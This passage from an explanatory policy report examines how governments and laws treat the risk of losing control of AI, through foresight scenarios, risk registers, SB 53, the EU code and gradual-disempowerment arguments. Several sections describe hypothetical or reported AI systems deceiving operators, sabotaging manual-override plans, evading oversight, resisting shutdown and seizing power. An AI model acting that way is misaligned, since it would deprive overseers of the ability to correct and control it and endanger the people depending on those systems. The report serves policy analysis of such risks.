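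The final report may not reflect the views of everyone at the workshop, and it isn't Canadian government policy. But it shows how much the starting questions affect the scenarios. Cass-Beggs and da Mota used whether AI stays controllable as one of their three variables, and GO-Science included it in its security uncertainty. Policy Horizons Canada started from insights about subjects such as privacy and bias, so its scenarios had no obvious place for a takeover.

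### Using a scenario that has no probability

GO-Science recommends that departments use its scenarios to stress-test policies by asking how each would perform in each future. Suppose a grid company lets software run its control room, and policy requires an engineer to approve every plan. This probably works in Slow Burn, and it works in Augmented Growth as long as the engineers keep their skills. In Transformation Economy, they approve more and more plans without much thought. In Take-Off, they approve plans they can't understand from a system that may be deceiving them.

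The officials might then add a second policy of maintaining a way to disconnect the software and run the grid by hand, with a full rehearsal every year. That would help in Take-Off, unless the system had found a way to sabotage it. It would also help in Open Frontier, where rogue systems cause outages, and after an ordinary software fault. A measure that helps in most of the scenarios is a good candidate even if nobody knows which one will happen.

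In backcasting, officials choose the future they want and work backwards to the present. If ministers want engineers to be able to run the grid without AI in 2030, the grid company has to pass a full rehearsal in 2029. To do that, it has to finish training enough people in 2028, so the regulator has to order the training in 2027. Officials also separate what Britain controls, such as whether a British company has to train its engineers, from what it can only influence, such as whether an American developer delays a new model.

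Neither method can settle how much to spend. Officials also need at least a rough estimate of likelihood, though sometimes a very rough one is enough. If the rehearsals cost £20 million a year and would prevent a £5 billion disaster, they are worth the money when the yearly chance of that disaster is above 0.4% (£20 million ÷ £5 billion). Officials then only need to agree on whether the chance is above 0.4%, not on its exact value.

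Cass-Beggs and da Mota make a similar argument on a larger scale: even if the chance of human-level AI or superintelligence in the next five years were only 5%, governments would be irresponsible not to have plans. The 5% is hypothetical, and it refers to someone building such AI, not to people losing control of it. The argument is persuasive for making plans, which costs little, but less so for very expensive measures, where it matters a lot whether the true figure is 5% or 0.05%.

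### Do vivid stories mislead?

The leaked memo makes Take-Off easier to picture, but it can't make the scenario more probable, because a system could hide its goals with or without a memo. People who judge the more detailed version of a story to be more likely are committing what psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

As in a futures wheel, the chances multiply, so if each of Take-Off's first five steps had a 70% chance, the scenario would have only a 17% chance (0.7⁵). A reader who found every step believable could easily assume a much higher figure. GO-Science tells users to suspend disbelief to some extent, which is reasonable for an afternoon's workshop, but they may not go back to questioning the scenario afterwards.

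Loss of control in general is more likely than the Take-Off scenario, because Take-Off is only one route to it. People could also lose control without an arms race, a memo or a system that outperforms every expert. Each added detail makes Take-Off less probable without making loss of control in general unlikely, so an official who rejects the scenario still has to consider the broader risk.

Planners also need concrete cases. A grid company can't do much with a general instruction to prepare for loss of control. If it is asked to imagine that its software has run smoothly for three years, that its engineers approve everything and that the stop command may not work, it can check whether there is a switch the software can't reach. The exercise can be worthwhile even if that exact scenario never happens.

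Planning around one vivid scenario can also make a plan too narrow. A team that has rehearsed only Take-Off may look for a scheming superintelligence and overlook engineers who no longer read what they approve. Using all five contrasting scenarios helps to prevent this. GO-Science reports that when Britain's health department adapted the set, it assumed that AI would be advanced and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. This was sensible for focusing on the hardest problems, but it left out Open Frontier, in which much less capable systems escape their operators' control.

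## How do national risk registers and laws classify loss of control?

Britain's National Risk Register treats AI as a chronic risk, so it gives loss of control no score for likelihood or impact. A minister has confirmed that a separate government register of AI risks includes loss-of-control scenarios, but has not said how officials rate them. Official documents in the United States and China describe AI taking power from people but give no probability. The European Union and California have written loss of control into rules for AI developers. Those rules need a definition of loss of control, but not an agreed estimate of its likelihood.

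### How a register scores a disaster

Each risk in the British register belongs to a government department, which estimates how likely and how harmful the risk's reasonable worst-case scenario would be. The likelihood is the chance that the scenario happens at least once in the assessment period. According to the UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2023), departments use data, models and expert judgement to estimate it for accidents and natural hazards. For attacks, they assess the attacker's intent and capability and the target's vulnerability, and combine these into a single percentage.

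The top likelihood score starts at 25% because all the risks in the register are fairly unlikely. Departments also attach a confidence rating based on the quality of the evidence and the assumptions behind the estimate.

The impact score mainly reflects harm within the UK. The thresholds for deaths and economic cost show how the scale works:

| Impact score | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|
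| 1 | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Suppose the AI system in the grid company's control room cuts off several cities for three days, causing 300 deaths and £4 billion in losses. Both figures would score 4 for impact. If assessors thought this had a 2% chance of happening within five years, its likelihood score would be 3. The method can score a disaster of this size even when AI causes it.

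The scale for deaths can't distinguish between the very worst outcomes. Each step is about five times the one before, but the scale stops at 5, so a disaster that killed 2,000 people would get the same score as human extinction. If the steps continued, the death of everybody in Britain would score 11.

### Why loss of control is hard to score

Guidance for the departments responsible for the risks, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), requires a worst-case scenario to be based on suitable background information, such as intelligence reports, accurate datasets or historical precedent, but there is no dataset of AI takeovers.

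Risk registers can include risks without precedent. The 2026 register includes a pandemic from an unknown pathogen and a nuclear miscalculation between other countries. But earlier pandemics give planners some idea of how fast a new disease could spread and how many people could fall ill, while planners have no comparable record for AI.

Relying on precedent can also mislead planners. Before 2023, the register's pandemic scenario was based on a disease like influenza, and the compilers expected plans for influenza to work for other respiratory diseases too. After COVID-19, they replaced the scenario with a more general one. Planners who wait for a good precedent before they consider loss of control could make a similar mistake, because the second serious case might look quite different from the first.

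Even with a clear scenario, assessors would struggle to choose a likelihood band. The MIT survey's figure of about 17% for misaligned AI would score 4, while the much lower estimates from forecasting tournaments would score 1 or 2. These estimates are based on different definitions of catastrophe and cover the whole world rather than Britain, but an assessor would have to choose one definition and one number.

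Accidents are assessed over five years and malicious acts over two, which creates another problem because an AI system that resists its operators isn't clearly either one. Suppose the danger has a 10% chance of occurring within five years, spread evenly over time. It scores 4 as an accident but 3 as a malicious act, because its chance of occurring within two years is only about 4%. If AI is becoming more capable, less of the danger falls in the first two years, and the gap between the two probabilities widens.

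The method for attacks may nevertheless suit active loss of control better than the method for accidents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives three conditions for active loss of control (capability, propensity and opportunity), which resemble an attacker's capability, an attacker's intent and a target's vulnerability. Assessors could therefore adapt a method they already use, although they would have to judge an AI system's propensities instead of a terrorist group's intentions.

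Passive loss of control is harder to classify as an event that happens "at least once" in five years, because a gradual change has no starting date.

### AI in the British registers

AI first appeared in the register in 2023, as Tech Monitor reported at the time. It had a short passage alongside other examples of chronic risks: climate change, antimicrobial resistance and organised crime. None of them had a score. The register was based on a classified assessment that the government completed in autumn 2022. The government had dropped chronic risks from that assessment and was still setting up a separate process for them.

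The 2023 passage mentions harmful misinformation and a loss of economic competitiveness as possible effects of AI. It notes uncertainty about how AI could transform society, and promises an international summit and a central team to monitor AI risks. It doesn't mention AI escaping control.

The UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025) again excluded chronic risks. The government wanted the register to be as useful as possible to emergency planners, and considered that long-term risks need a different process. It already had that process by then, and it published the first results in July 2025 as the Chronic Risks Analysis.

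GO-Science and the Cabinet Office jointly developed the method for this analysis. They concluded that assessments based on probability work less well for risks that are lasting and affect whole systems. For each of the 26 risks, they instead describe the present situation, short-term trends and longer-term uncertainties. They used existing government scenarios and held workshops where none existed.

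The four-page entry on AI comes closest to loss of control in its definition, which includes the risk of AI advancing faster than safety measures. The rest is about people misusing AI, biased systems, and effects on jobs, privacy, inequality and energy use. The longer-term uncertainties are how many jobs AI will replace and whether an arms race will make it harder for countries to agree on how to manage misuse. A connected risk, the dominance of a few technology companies, includes the possibility of companies weakening governments' control by threatening to leave.

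This omission is surprising because GO-Science had already written two scenarios about misaligned AI in 2023. Passive loss of control would also have fit naturally in an analysis of chronic risks.

Readers could still identify passive loss of control as a risk by following the instructions at the front of the analysis. These suggest choosing several chronic risks, writing a short scenario in which they combine, and using a futures wheel to trace the consequences over 20 years. The worked example combines AI, cyber threats and skills shortages, and ends with companies that can't hire enough people to defend themselves against AI-designed ransomware. A grid company that combined the same AI and skills risks might write a scenario in which it buys software because it can't find enough engineers, and ends up unable to run the grid by hand.

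The latest register, published on 14 July 2026, has 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, including new entries for a mass failure of digital services, disruption to data infrastructure and interference in democracy. The UK Government's guide to this edition still gives AI as an example of a chronic risk, and its list of the most significant risks contains nothing about AI escaping control. But departments must now show how chronic risks, including AI, could contribute to acute ones. The guide's example is AI that makes cyber attacks faster and easier to launch.

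One of the new scenarios involves losing control of critical systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes an attacker planting destructive malware at a water company, which then can't see or control its own equipment. Recovery could take months, and people could die. Officials were therefore able to write and score a scenario about lost control when a human attacker was responsible. An AI system that locked the company out of its equipment could have much the same effects.

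The government's public register omits a small number of highly sensitive details that appear in the classified version, so officials could have written an AI scenario that isn't public.

### MI5's warning and the separate AI register

In its October 2025 annual threat update, MI5 warned about AI evading human oversight. Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, spoke of "potential future risks" and said he was not forecasting a Hollywood film scenario. He said he was broadly optimistic about technology and that AI might never mean people any harm, but that it would be "reckless" to ignore its potential to cause harm.

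McCallum's warning attracted attention because of who gave it, but its content is closer to horizon scanning than to a threat assessment. He described a possibility that the security agencies should start thinking about, and gave no likelihood, date or example of a system that had escaped.

Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative peer, based a question on the speech, asking how the government would keep advanced AI safe and controllable. The House of Lords scheduled a short debate for 8 January 2026. The House of Lords Library told peers in a briefing that experts agreed AI could not yet undermine human control but disagreed about when, if ever, active loss of control would become a significant risk. Britain had no law specific to AI. In its 2024 manifesto, Labour had promised binding rules for the companies behind the most powerful models, but the government had not published a bill.

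The following month, the independent MP Iqbal Mohamed asked in a written parliamentary question whether the next edition of the register would include AI loss-of-control scenarios (*Artificial Intelligence*, Mohamed and Jarvis, 2026). Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied on 25 February without saying yes or no. He said that the existing register already referred to AI as a chronic risk. He added that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had its own AI risk register, which covered threats to national security, defence, the economy and society, and included loss-of-control scenarios.

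The reply is stronger evidence of official concern than a foresight report would be, because a minister confirmed that the government's list of AI risks includes loss of control. But Jarvis gave no definition, likelihood or impact for the scenarios, so a power company can't use them to plan and outside experts can't challenge them.

A week later, the technology minister Kanishka Narayan was asked how the government coordinated its preparations for loss of control across departments. In *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), he described research instead. The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was studying whether AI could evade human control and was supporting a fund of up to £27 million for alignment research. That work might prevent an emergency, but Narayan didn't explain who would be in charge during one.

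### What the label changes

The government puts one department in charge of each acute risk. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a report on how the plan is being carried out, makes that department responsible for planning, response and recovery. The register gives other users a common scenario to work from. These users include utilities, charities and the 38 local forums in England that bring together the emergency services and other responders.

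Chronic risks also need government action, but according to the 2023 register, this usually means changing strategy and policy rather than making emergency plans. The measures listed in the Chronic Risks Analysis are only examples and may not be current policy.

If the blocked stop command were classified as an acute risk, the lead department would have to plan for it, and the grid company would know roughly how long a blackout to prepare for. Under the chronic label, the company gets some background on AI and instructions for running a workshop.

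The government has a good answer to part of this objection. It chooses scenarios with consequences that many disasters share and prepares for those, rather than trying to list every possible disaster. A hospital needs a working generator in a blackout whether a storm, a hacker or an AI system caused it, so it may not need a separate AI scenario.

The cause of a blackout probably matters to the engineers trying to end it. An AI system acting to keep control might interfere with the restart or give false readings, which a storm would not do. In October 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* acknowledged that a major incident involving AI agents could develop faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments are designed to handle, and that responding to one would require new expertise.

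The government could also include AI in both the register and the Chronic Risks Analysis, as it already does with terrorism and cyber attacks. The register scores individual attacks, while the Chronic Risks Analysis covers how each threat is changing. For AI, the register could include a blocked stop command, and the chronic analysis could cover the gradual loss of skilled engineers.

### From chronic risk to cyber incident

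Ministers began to treat loss of control more like an acute risk after a series of incidents during development or testing in summer 2026, in which AI agents went beyond what their operators intended. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament on 7 September that the government had committed £115 million to two programmes, one for biosecurity and one to build a capability to respond to incidents involving AI agents.

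Narayan argued that existing security practices and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the incidents. On that view, loss of control is a cyber security problem, and the government is considering legal changes along the same lines. In October the Cabinet Office announced that it would explore strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and related rules to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI-related risks, expressly including "AI loss of control risk, where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight". It would also look at how organisations could report near misses.

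If Parliament agreed, some operators of essential services could have a legal duty to prepare for loss of control before the national register included a scenario for it. Near-miss reports could provide some of the evidence assessors need to write that scenario.

But this approach mainly covers active loss of control. The grid company's engineers could approve every plan unread, even if its cyber security were excellent and its software did exactly what it was designed to do. The company would have no incident to report, because no system would have evaded anyone.

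The change may at least make coordination easier. The technology department answered the question about preparedness in March, but Narayan's September statement came from the Cabinet Office, which also publishes the register. A department responsible for both AI policy and emergency planning has less excuse for keeping the two kinds of scenario separate.

### Do registers neglect extreme risks?

When AI first appeared in the register in 2023, critics accused ministers of not knowing how to respond to it, according to Tech Monitor. *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, a 2021 report by a House of Lords committee, had already argued that the government dealt poorly with unlikely events that would do enormous damage. The government took the committee's inquiry into account when it revised the register's method, and extended the assessment period for accidents and natural hazards to five years.

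The method is still biased against extreme risks, because it excludes highly unlikely scenarios and caps the impact score. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that an AI catastrophe kills all 69 million people in Britain within five years, and a 10% chance that a chemical disaster kills 2,000. Both score 5 for impact, but the chemical disaster looks far more urgent because it scores 4 for likelihood and the AI catastrophe scores 1. But the expected number of deaths is 69,000 for the AI catastrophe and 200 for the chemical disaster. These probabilities are invented, and a planner might reasonably distrust the first one, but if it were right, the matrix would rank the two risks in the wrong order.

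The government's main defence is that the register is a tool for emergency planners. In *Climate Change*, a written answer to a question about climate risk, Jarvis (2025) explained that the register focuses on separate events that need an emergency response and are likely within two to five years. "Likely" is a strange word here, since a 26% chance gets the register's highest likelihood score. The point about emergency response is more persuasive, because a local fire service can prepare for a three-day blackout but can do little about a superintelligence that already controls the country.

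A lack of evidence is a weaker reason for leaving out loss of control, because the register already shows uncertainty with lines extending from each risk's position on the chart. Assessors could draw very long lines for an AI scenario. They could also keep the scenario narrow, such as three days without control of the grid, to give planners something practical to do. The permanent loss of human power would then belong in the Chronic Risks Analysis, whose AI entry currently omits it.

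### Canada, the United States and China

Canada's AI Risk Inventory of May 2023 has no separate category for loss of control. The Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, part of the Privy Council Office, wrote the two-page summary for official use, and the Foreign Interference Commission (2024) made it public. One page covers general problems, including job losses, biased systems and regulators who can't keep up. The other covers hostile states, criminals and extremists, who would "almost certainly" use AI for purposes such as disinformation, cyber attacks and weapons.

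The analysts nevertheless described several elements of loss of control. They warned that nobody could reliably test AI systems, that even developers didn't fully understand them, and that their abilities could improve in sudden, unintended leaps. They expected society to come to depend on AI as infrastructure, and thought that unpredictable autonomous weapons could cause accidents or escalate a conflict. They didn't combine these points into a scenario in which people can't regain control, or score any of the risks. Two years later, the same office held the workshop that considered a rogue superintelligence, so the lack of a category in 2023 didn't mean that it had permanently dismissed the danger as unimportant.

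The United States has a more formal assessment because a 2022 law required the Department of Homeland Security to examine risks that could seriously set back human civilisation. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), produced in response, covers AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, abrupt climate change, asteroid and comet impacts, and supervolcanoes. It reviews existing research on each hazard's likelihood and consequences, how the risk is changing and the quality of the evidence.

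In an assessment of six hazards, Willis and colleagues found that the risk from AI was increasing. AI could make other catastrophes more likely or more severe, and it could also lead to human disempowerment. But the likelihood of these outcomes was too uncertain for the kind of estimate that scientists can make for asteroids, whose orbits they can track and whose past impacts left craters. The assessment shows that a government can include AI in a formal comparison of risks while admitting that it has no good estimate of their likelihood.

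China's wording is the most direct. The *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), issued by a national standards committee for cyber security, lists the risk of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future. It describes AI that obtains outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and tries to seize control from humans. The second version, from September 2025, makes preventing loss of control one of its guiding principles. It also proposes grading AI risks by where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread.

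This is much closer to "end of dominance of humans" than anything in the British registers. But the framework is guidance on managing AI and gives no probability that AI will seize control. Including self-awareness is unnecessary, since a system could copy itself and resist shutdown without being aware of anything.

### How laws define it

Legal rules have to define a risk more precisely than a register, which can leave it vague until someone has to plan for it. Companies have to know what the rules require, and regulators have to know when a company has failed to comply.

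The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most advanced models who sign the code must assess loss of control as one of four specified risks, alongside large-scale cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and it sets no minimum amount of damage. Companies set their own levels of risk and decide in advance which are unacceptable.

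California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI signed in September 2025, sets a minimum level of harm for loss of control to count as a catastrophic risk. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. These include the risk that a model evades the control of its developer or user and contributes to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", but the law doesn't define that as a percentage.

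An incident with 51 deaths would pass the threshold for a catastrophe in California's SB 53, but would score only 3 out of 5 for deaths in the British register. British officials use their scale to compare national emergencies, whereas California's threshold determines which dangers a developer has to address in advance.

SB 53 also requires developers to report some incidents far below the catastrophic threshold, including a loss of control that injures one person. Even if nobody is hurt, developers must report a model that deceives them to get around safety controls outside a test, if the deception shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

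Neither set of rules would do much about the engineers who approve plans without reading them. California's definition covers only cases in which a model evades control. Both sets of rules also place most duties on the companies that develop AI, but passive loss of control depends largely on the organisations that use it.

| Body | Label | Definition | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Government, National Risk Register 2026 | AI as a chronic risk | None for loss of control in the guide | Chronic risks are not scored |
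| UK Government, Chronic Risks Analysis | Impacts from use and capability of AI | AI may outpace safety measures; the entry doesn't mention AI evading control | Description of trends, without probabilities |
| UK technology department's AI risk register, described by Mohamed and Jarvis | AI loss-of-control scenarios | Not given in the minister's answer | Not given in the minister's answer |
| Canadian Privy Council Office, released by the Foreign Interference Commission | No separate category | Related warnings about testing, sudden progress and autonomous weapons | None |
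| RAND for the US government | AI as a global catastrophic risk | Includes human disempowerment | Increasing, but likelihood uncertain |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework | AI becoming uncontrollable | AI seeks power and tries to seize control from humans | Grades proposed in 2025; no probability |
| EU code of practice | Loss of control | People can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Developers set their own risk levels |
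| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | A model evades control and contributes to major harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage |

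## Who would gain the power that people lose?

The power that people lose could go to AI systems, to companies or a few rich individuals, to other countries or, through legal rights, to animals and ecosystems. Officials often mention several of these together, as the Joint Research Centre did on its card for loss of power by humans. But a measure that stops one of them from gaining power can make it easier for another to do so. People could also lose power without anybody gaining it if they came to depend on systems that nobody directs.

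### Four transfers of power

The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the 2023 Bletchley summit, describes two ways for power to pass from people to AI. People could increasingly hand over important decisions, often because AI makes them better or more cheaply, and then find it hard to take them back. Or AI systems could try to increase their influence. This is an early official version of the distinction between passive and active loss of control. Handing over decisions can also make it easier for AI to take control, as in the British Take-Off scenario.

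The paper mentions terrorists and people who regard advanced AI as humanity's natural successor as examples of those who might deliberately instruct AI to reduce human control. The paper isn't government policy, and it acknowledges that many experts think loss of control is very unlikely.

"Billionaires run the world", from the Canadian survey, is about power passing from the public to a few of its richest members. Policy Horizons Canada describes extremely wealthy people who use their platforms, companies, foundations and investments to shape public policy and bypass democratic principles. They could then acquire military capabilities or conduct their own diplomacy, without the constraints that bind diplomats and politicians. On average, respondents expected this in about five years, a year sooner than AI running wild. The entry doesn't mention AI, but the "strategic technologies" that Policy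 Horizons expects billionaires to control would presumably include it.

*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a report by RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, describes how AI could concentrate power. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work. If AGI replaced most workers, wages could collapse while the owners of the machines grew richer. A small group could also use AGI to seize power. An ordinary coup requires help from many soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse or reveal the plot, but AI systems could be completely loyal to one leader and keep that loyalty secret. The argument that such a coup could happen is mostly theoretical so far.

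American governments have been more concerned about power passing to other countries. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which Negele and colleagues quote, describes the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance". The Biden administration had also warned against giving up the country's technological edge. In this kind of transfer, one country gains the power that another loses, so humanity as a whole need not lose any.

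Negele and colleagues imagine a world of "AGI-makers and AGI-takers", in which the makers decide who gets access to their systems and on what terms. Europe has only about 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, so it could easily end up among the takers. How much this would matter depends partly on how much AI adds to economic growth, and economists disagree widely about that. Daron Acemoglu of MIT expects AI to add between 1.1% and 1.6% to output over a decade, while others predict growth of well over 10% a year. If two economies start out equal, one growing by 10% a year will be more than twice as large after ten years as one growing by 2%, but one that gains only what Acemoglu expects from AI will be barely larger than one that gains nothing.

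Power could pass to animals and ecosystems if lawmakers gave them rights, which is how the subject entered the Joint Research Centre's cluster. New Zealand did something similar in 2017, when its parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person as part of a settlement with the Māori tribes who had long campaigned for it. The tribes and the government each nominate one guardian to act for the river. People wrote the law and speak for the river, so in practice some people gained power over what others may do there. Unlike a river, an advanced AI system might use any rights it had to demand more.

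Some remedies for one transfer could contribute to another:

| Measure | Transfer it makes harder | Transfer it could make easier |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems always obey their owners | From people to AI | From the public to the owners |
| AI systems refuse orders they judge illegitimate | From the public to the leaders of a coup | From people to AI, which would decide what is legitimate |
| A government takes over the leading AI company | From the public to the company | From the public to whoever runs the government |
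| A country races to build the most capable AI | From that country to its rivals | From people to AI, if developers cut back on testing |

### The Joint Research Centre's study of democracy

In 2026 the Joint Research Centre published another foresight study, which is much clearer about who might gain power. Dujardin, Goran and colleagues (2026), in *Futures of EU democracy*, started from three challenges: falling public support for democracy, the declining quality of its institutions, and the effects of AI. They looked for developments that could push against current trends, explored them with nearly 90 experts, and combined the results of the futures wheels into four scenarios:

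- **AI-facilitated direct democracy:** citizens make policy themselves with the help of AI, but may be overwhelmed by the number of decisions and let software vote for them.
- **Citizen pushback:** people who have lost faith in mainstream politics form self-governing communities, often off the grid.
- **Technocratic governance overreach:** unelected experts take over the work of government and do it well at first, but checks on their power gradually disappear.
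- **Big Tech power grab:** technology companies turn into corporate states, and people take part in government through a system of tokens.

Experts gain power in one of these scenarios and companies in another, while citizens who push back recover some of their own. In none of them does AI pursue power for itself. AI comes closest to governing in the scenario with the most direct participation. The EU Policy Lab's *Democracy under pressure* (2026), a summary of the study, describes citizens in this scenario as "key actors", but AI-powered technology "runs the decision-making processes". A citizen whose software casts several hundred votes a year still has the right to vote, but the software's designers may have more influence over the result.

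Dujardin and colleagues call concentration of power a key systemic risk, whether it occurs in "technocratic executives, AI-driven systems, or corporate structures". For all three, they recommend checks and balances, a variety of institutions and strong independent oversight. These defences are well tested against ambitious officials, but they would work against AI only if the overseers could understand its decisions and overrule them. An oversight body that used the same AI for its checks might miss a problem.

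The scenarios are deliberately extreme, and Dujardin and colleagues don't consider them probable. The Commission's in-house AI tool helped draft parts of the scenarios and conclusions, which is a small example of the delegation they describe.

### From better machines to weaker people

Superior ability doesn't automatically bring power. A chess program can beat every human player and still has no say in how a chess club spends its money. The most complete argument that AI's abilities would nevertheless cost people their power comes from Kulveit and colleagues (2025), whom Negele and colleagues cite on "gradual disempowerment". It doesn't require an AI system that wants power, and has four main premises:

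1. AI comes to do most useful work better or more cheaply than people.
2. Companies and governments adopt it, because those that don't fall behind.
3. They then depend less on people's work, consent and expertise.
4. Institutions that depend less on people respond less to what people want.

If all four are true, people lose influence even though nobody planned it and every machine follows its instructions. For example, a government that lives on income tax has a practical reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and employed. If it lived mainly on taxes from AI companies' profits, that reason would be much weaker. Workers could still go on strike, but a strike has little effect when machines do the work. A ruler with an army of machines would not have to worry about soldiers refusing to fire on a crowd.

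People might try to use one kind of power to protect another. Voters could elect politicians who promised to keep people in important jobs. But companies that profit from replacing workers would have reason to spend some of those profits influencing politicians and public opinion. If they succeeded, they could replace more workers and afford more influence. People's economic, political and cultural power could therefore decline together, with none reliably protecting the others.

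The fourth premise is the most doubtful, because governments can evidently keep listening to people whose labour they don't need. Most pensioners do no paid work, yet democratic governments spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Norway receives large revenues from an oil industry that employs a small part of its population, and it remains a responsive democracy.

But a vote has an effect only if officials, judges, police officers and soldiers respect the result, and in Norway all of these are people. They have families who use public services, and they can refuse an illegal order. The argument is therefore weaker when a state no longer needs most people to work than when it no longer needs people to run it.

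It's also unclear whether anyone would gain the lost power. Competition could force even the owners of AI companies, who seem the most likely to gain it, to automate their own decisions, leaving them very rich but with little control. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 5 to 20 years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore". In that future, financial and political systems would continue to operate, but nobody would understand them well enough to direct them.

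### "Ability is not authority"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that more capable AI will more or less automatically become more powerful. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, and much of people's work to become controlling AI. They present this as a median outcome, not a certainty. Their examples of normal technologies include electricity and the internet, both of which changed the world. They later explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

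Plenty of everyday evidence supports their view. Tax lawyers know far more about tax than most members of parliament, but they can't set the rate. Physicists understood nuclear weapons better than the politicians who decided whether to use them. On this view, institutions determine how much power a capable system gets, so safety depends largely on their rules and incentives. The first premise of the disempowerment argument doesn't establish the conclusion without the second, and people can decide what to adopt.

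Critics doubt that people will be so free to decide. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a blog post about the disagreement, describes the objection that profits and the race between the United States and China will push institutions to adopt AI despite obstacles that would otherwise slow them. A hospital that wanted to keep its human administrators could find that its insurer, suppliers and competitors had all stopped employing theirs.

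Another essay, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, disputes the inference that AI is a normal technology if its effects are gradual. This is a good point, at least against anyone who finds slow change reassuring. Decades of steady adoption would fit both the theory that AI is a normal technology and the theory of gradual disempowerment.

The future of work is a harder problem for Narayanan and Kapoor. When machines replaced muscle power in the Industrial Revolution, people moved to jobs that relied on their brains. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks what human brain power will be used for once machines replace that too. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people will supervise AI. But if AI also becomes better and cheaper at supervising AI, a company has the same reason to replace the supervisor as it had to replace the worker. People would then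 keep the job only if the law required it or customers insisted on it.

The comparison with tax lawyers also has limits. A politician who distrusts one lawyer can ask another, and lawyers often disagree. If every ministry got its advice from the same two or three AI models, and nobody could check that advice independently, politicians could still reject it but would not know when they should.

Narayanan and Kapoor have continued to defend their view as AI has become more capable. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) applies it to that summer's incidents with AI agents and presents it as a middle ground between the cyber security and AI safety communities.

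### Laws, owners and off switches

People also have more direct means of control. AI systems generally can't own property or hold public office. Every data centre they run in has an owner, and someone else can usually cut off its electricity, which would make it hard for even a very capable system to govern a country.

These defences are better at stopping power from passing to AI than to AI's owners, because property law favours the owners. They also do more to protect people's right to decide than to ensure that people keep exercising it. A law can require a minister to sign every order, but it can't easily require the minister to think about each one. Lawmakers can also change the law, perhaps after well-funded lobbying.

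AI systems become harder to switch off as people come to depend on them. According to the UK government's 2023 paper, the cost of maintaining or restoring human control will rise as more of the economy relies on AI. AI could also alter complicated systems in ways that people struggle to understand, which would make the AI risky to remove. The paper compares this with climate change, which many people recognise but still find difficult to stop.

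### When a tax office can't go back

Delegation is often sensible, and people can often reverse it. Many governments have let central banks set interest rates, for example, and parliaments could take that power back. Whether people could reverse delegation to AI depends on whether alternatives to it are still available.

Suppose a country's tax authority employs 10,000 assessors, who each deal with 2,000 tax returns a year. The authority buys an AI system. In the first year, the system proposes a bill for each taxpayer and an assessor checks it. If ministers don't like the results, they can switch the system off and lose only the time it saved.

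Five years later, the software sends out the bills itself, and the authority has kept 1,000 assessors to handle appeals. Training a new assessor takes two years, and each experienced assessor can train three people at a time. If ministers wanted to go back, they would have 4,000 assessors after two years and 16,000 after four, so replacing the original staff would take about four years. If the authority had kept only 100 assessors, it would take about eight years.

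The country can't stop collecting taxes while it waits. Say that taxes bring in £500 billion a year and the authority would lose £100 billion of this without the software. Ministers discover that the software overcharges honest people by £5 billion a year. They have the legal right to switch it off, and the switch works. But if they consider only the money, they will leave it on unless the errors cost more than about £100 billion a year. They could try to repair the software instead, if somebody still understands it.

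Parliament then takes advantage of the software to pass a tax code that gives every household its own rate, which changes each month with the household's circumstances. No human assessor could apply this code, so training 10,000 new assessors would no longer be enough. Parliament would first have to write a simpler law, and everyone who benefited from the complicated one would object.

The company that sells the software has gained a lot of power, because it can charge almost as much as it would cost the government to do without the product. If the company is foreign, some power has also passed to another country. The software itself may have gained none, since it may have no goals of its own. Ministers have lost much of their freedom to choose, and taxpayers have lost power too if nobody can explain their tax bills.

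The authority could have avoided most of this fairly cheaply. Keeping 2,000 assessors on £60,000 salaries would cost £120 million a year, or about 0.02% of the revenue. They could work out a random sample of bills by hand, which would keep them in practice and reveal errors, and they could train most of the missing staff within two years. Parliament would also have to avoid passing laws that only a machine could apply. This is politically difficult because the assessors look more like a waste of money each year that the software works well.

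### The dispute of November 2026

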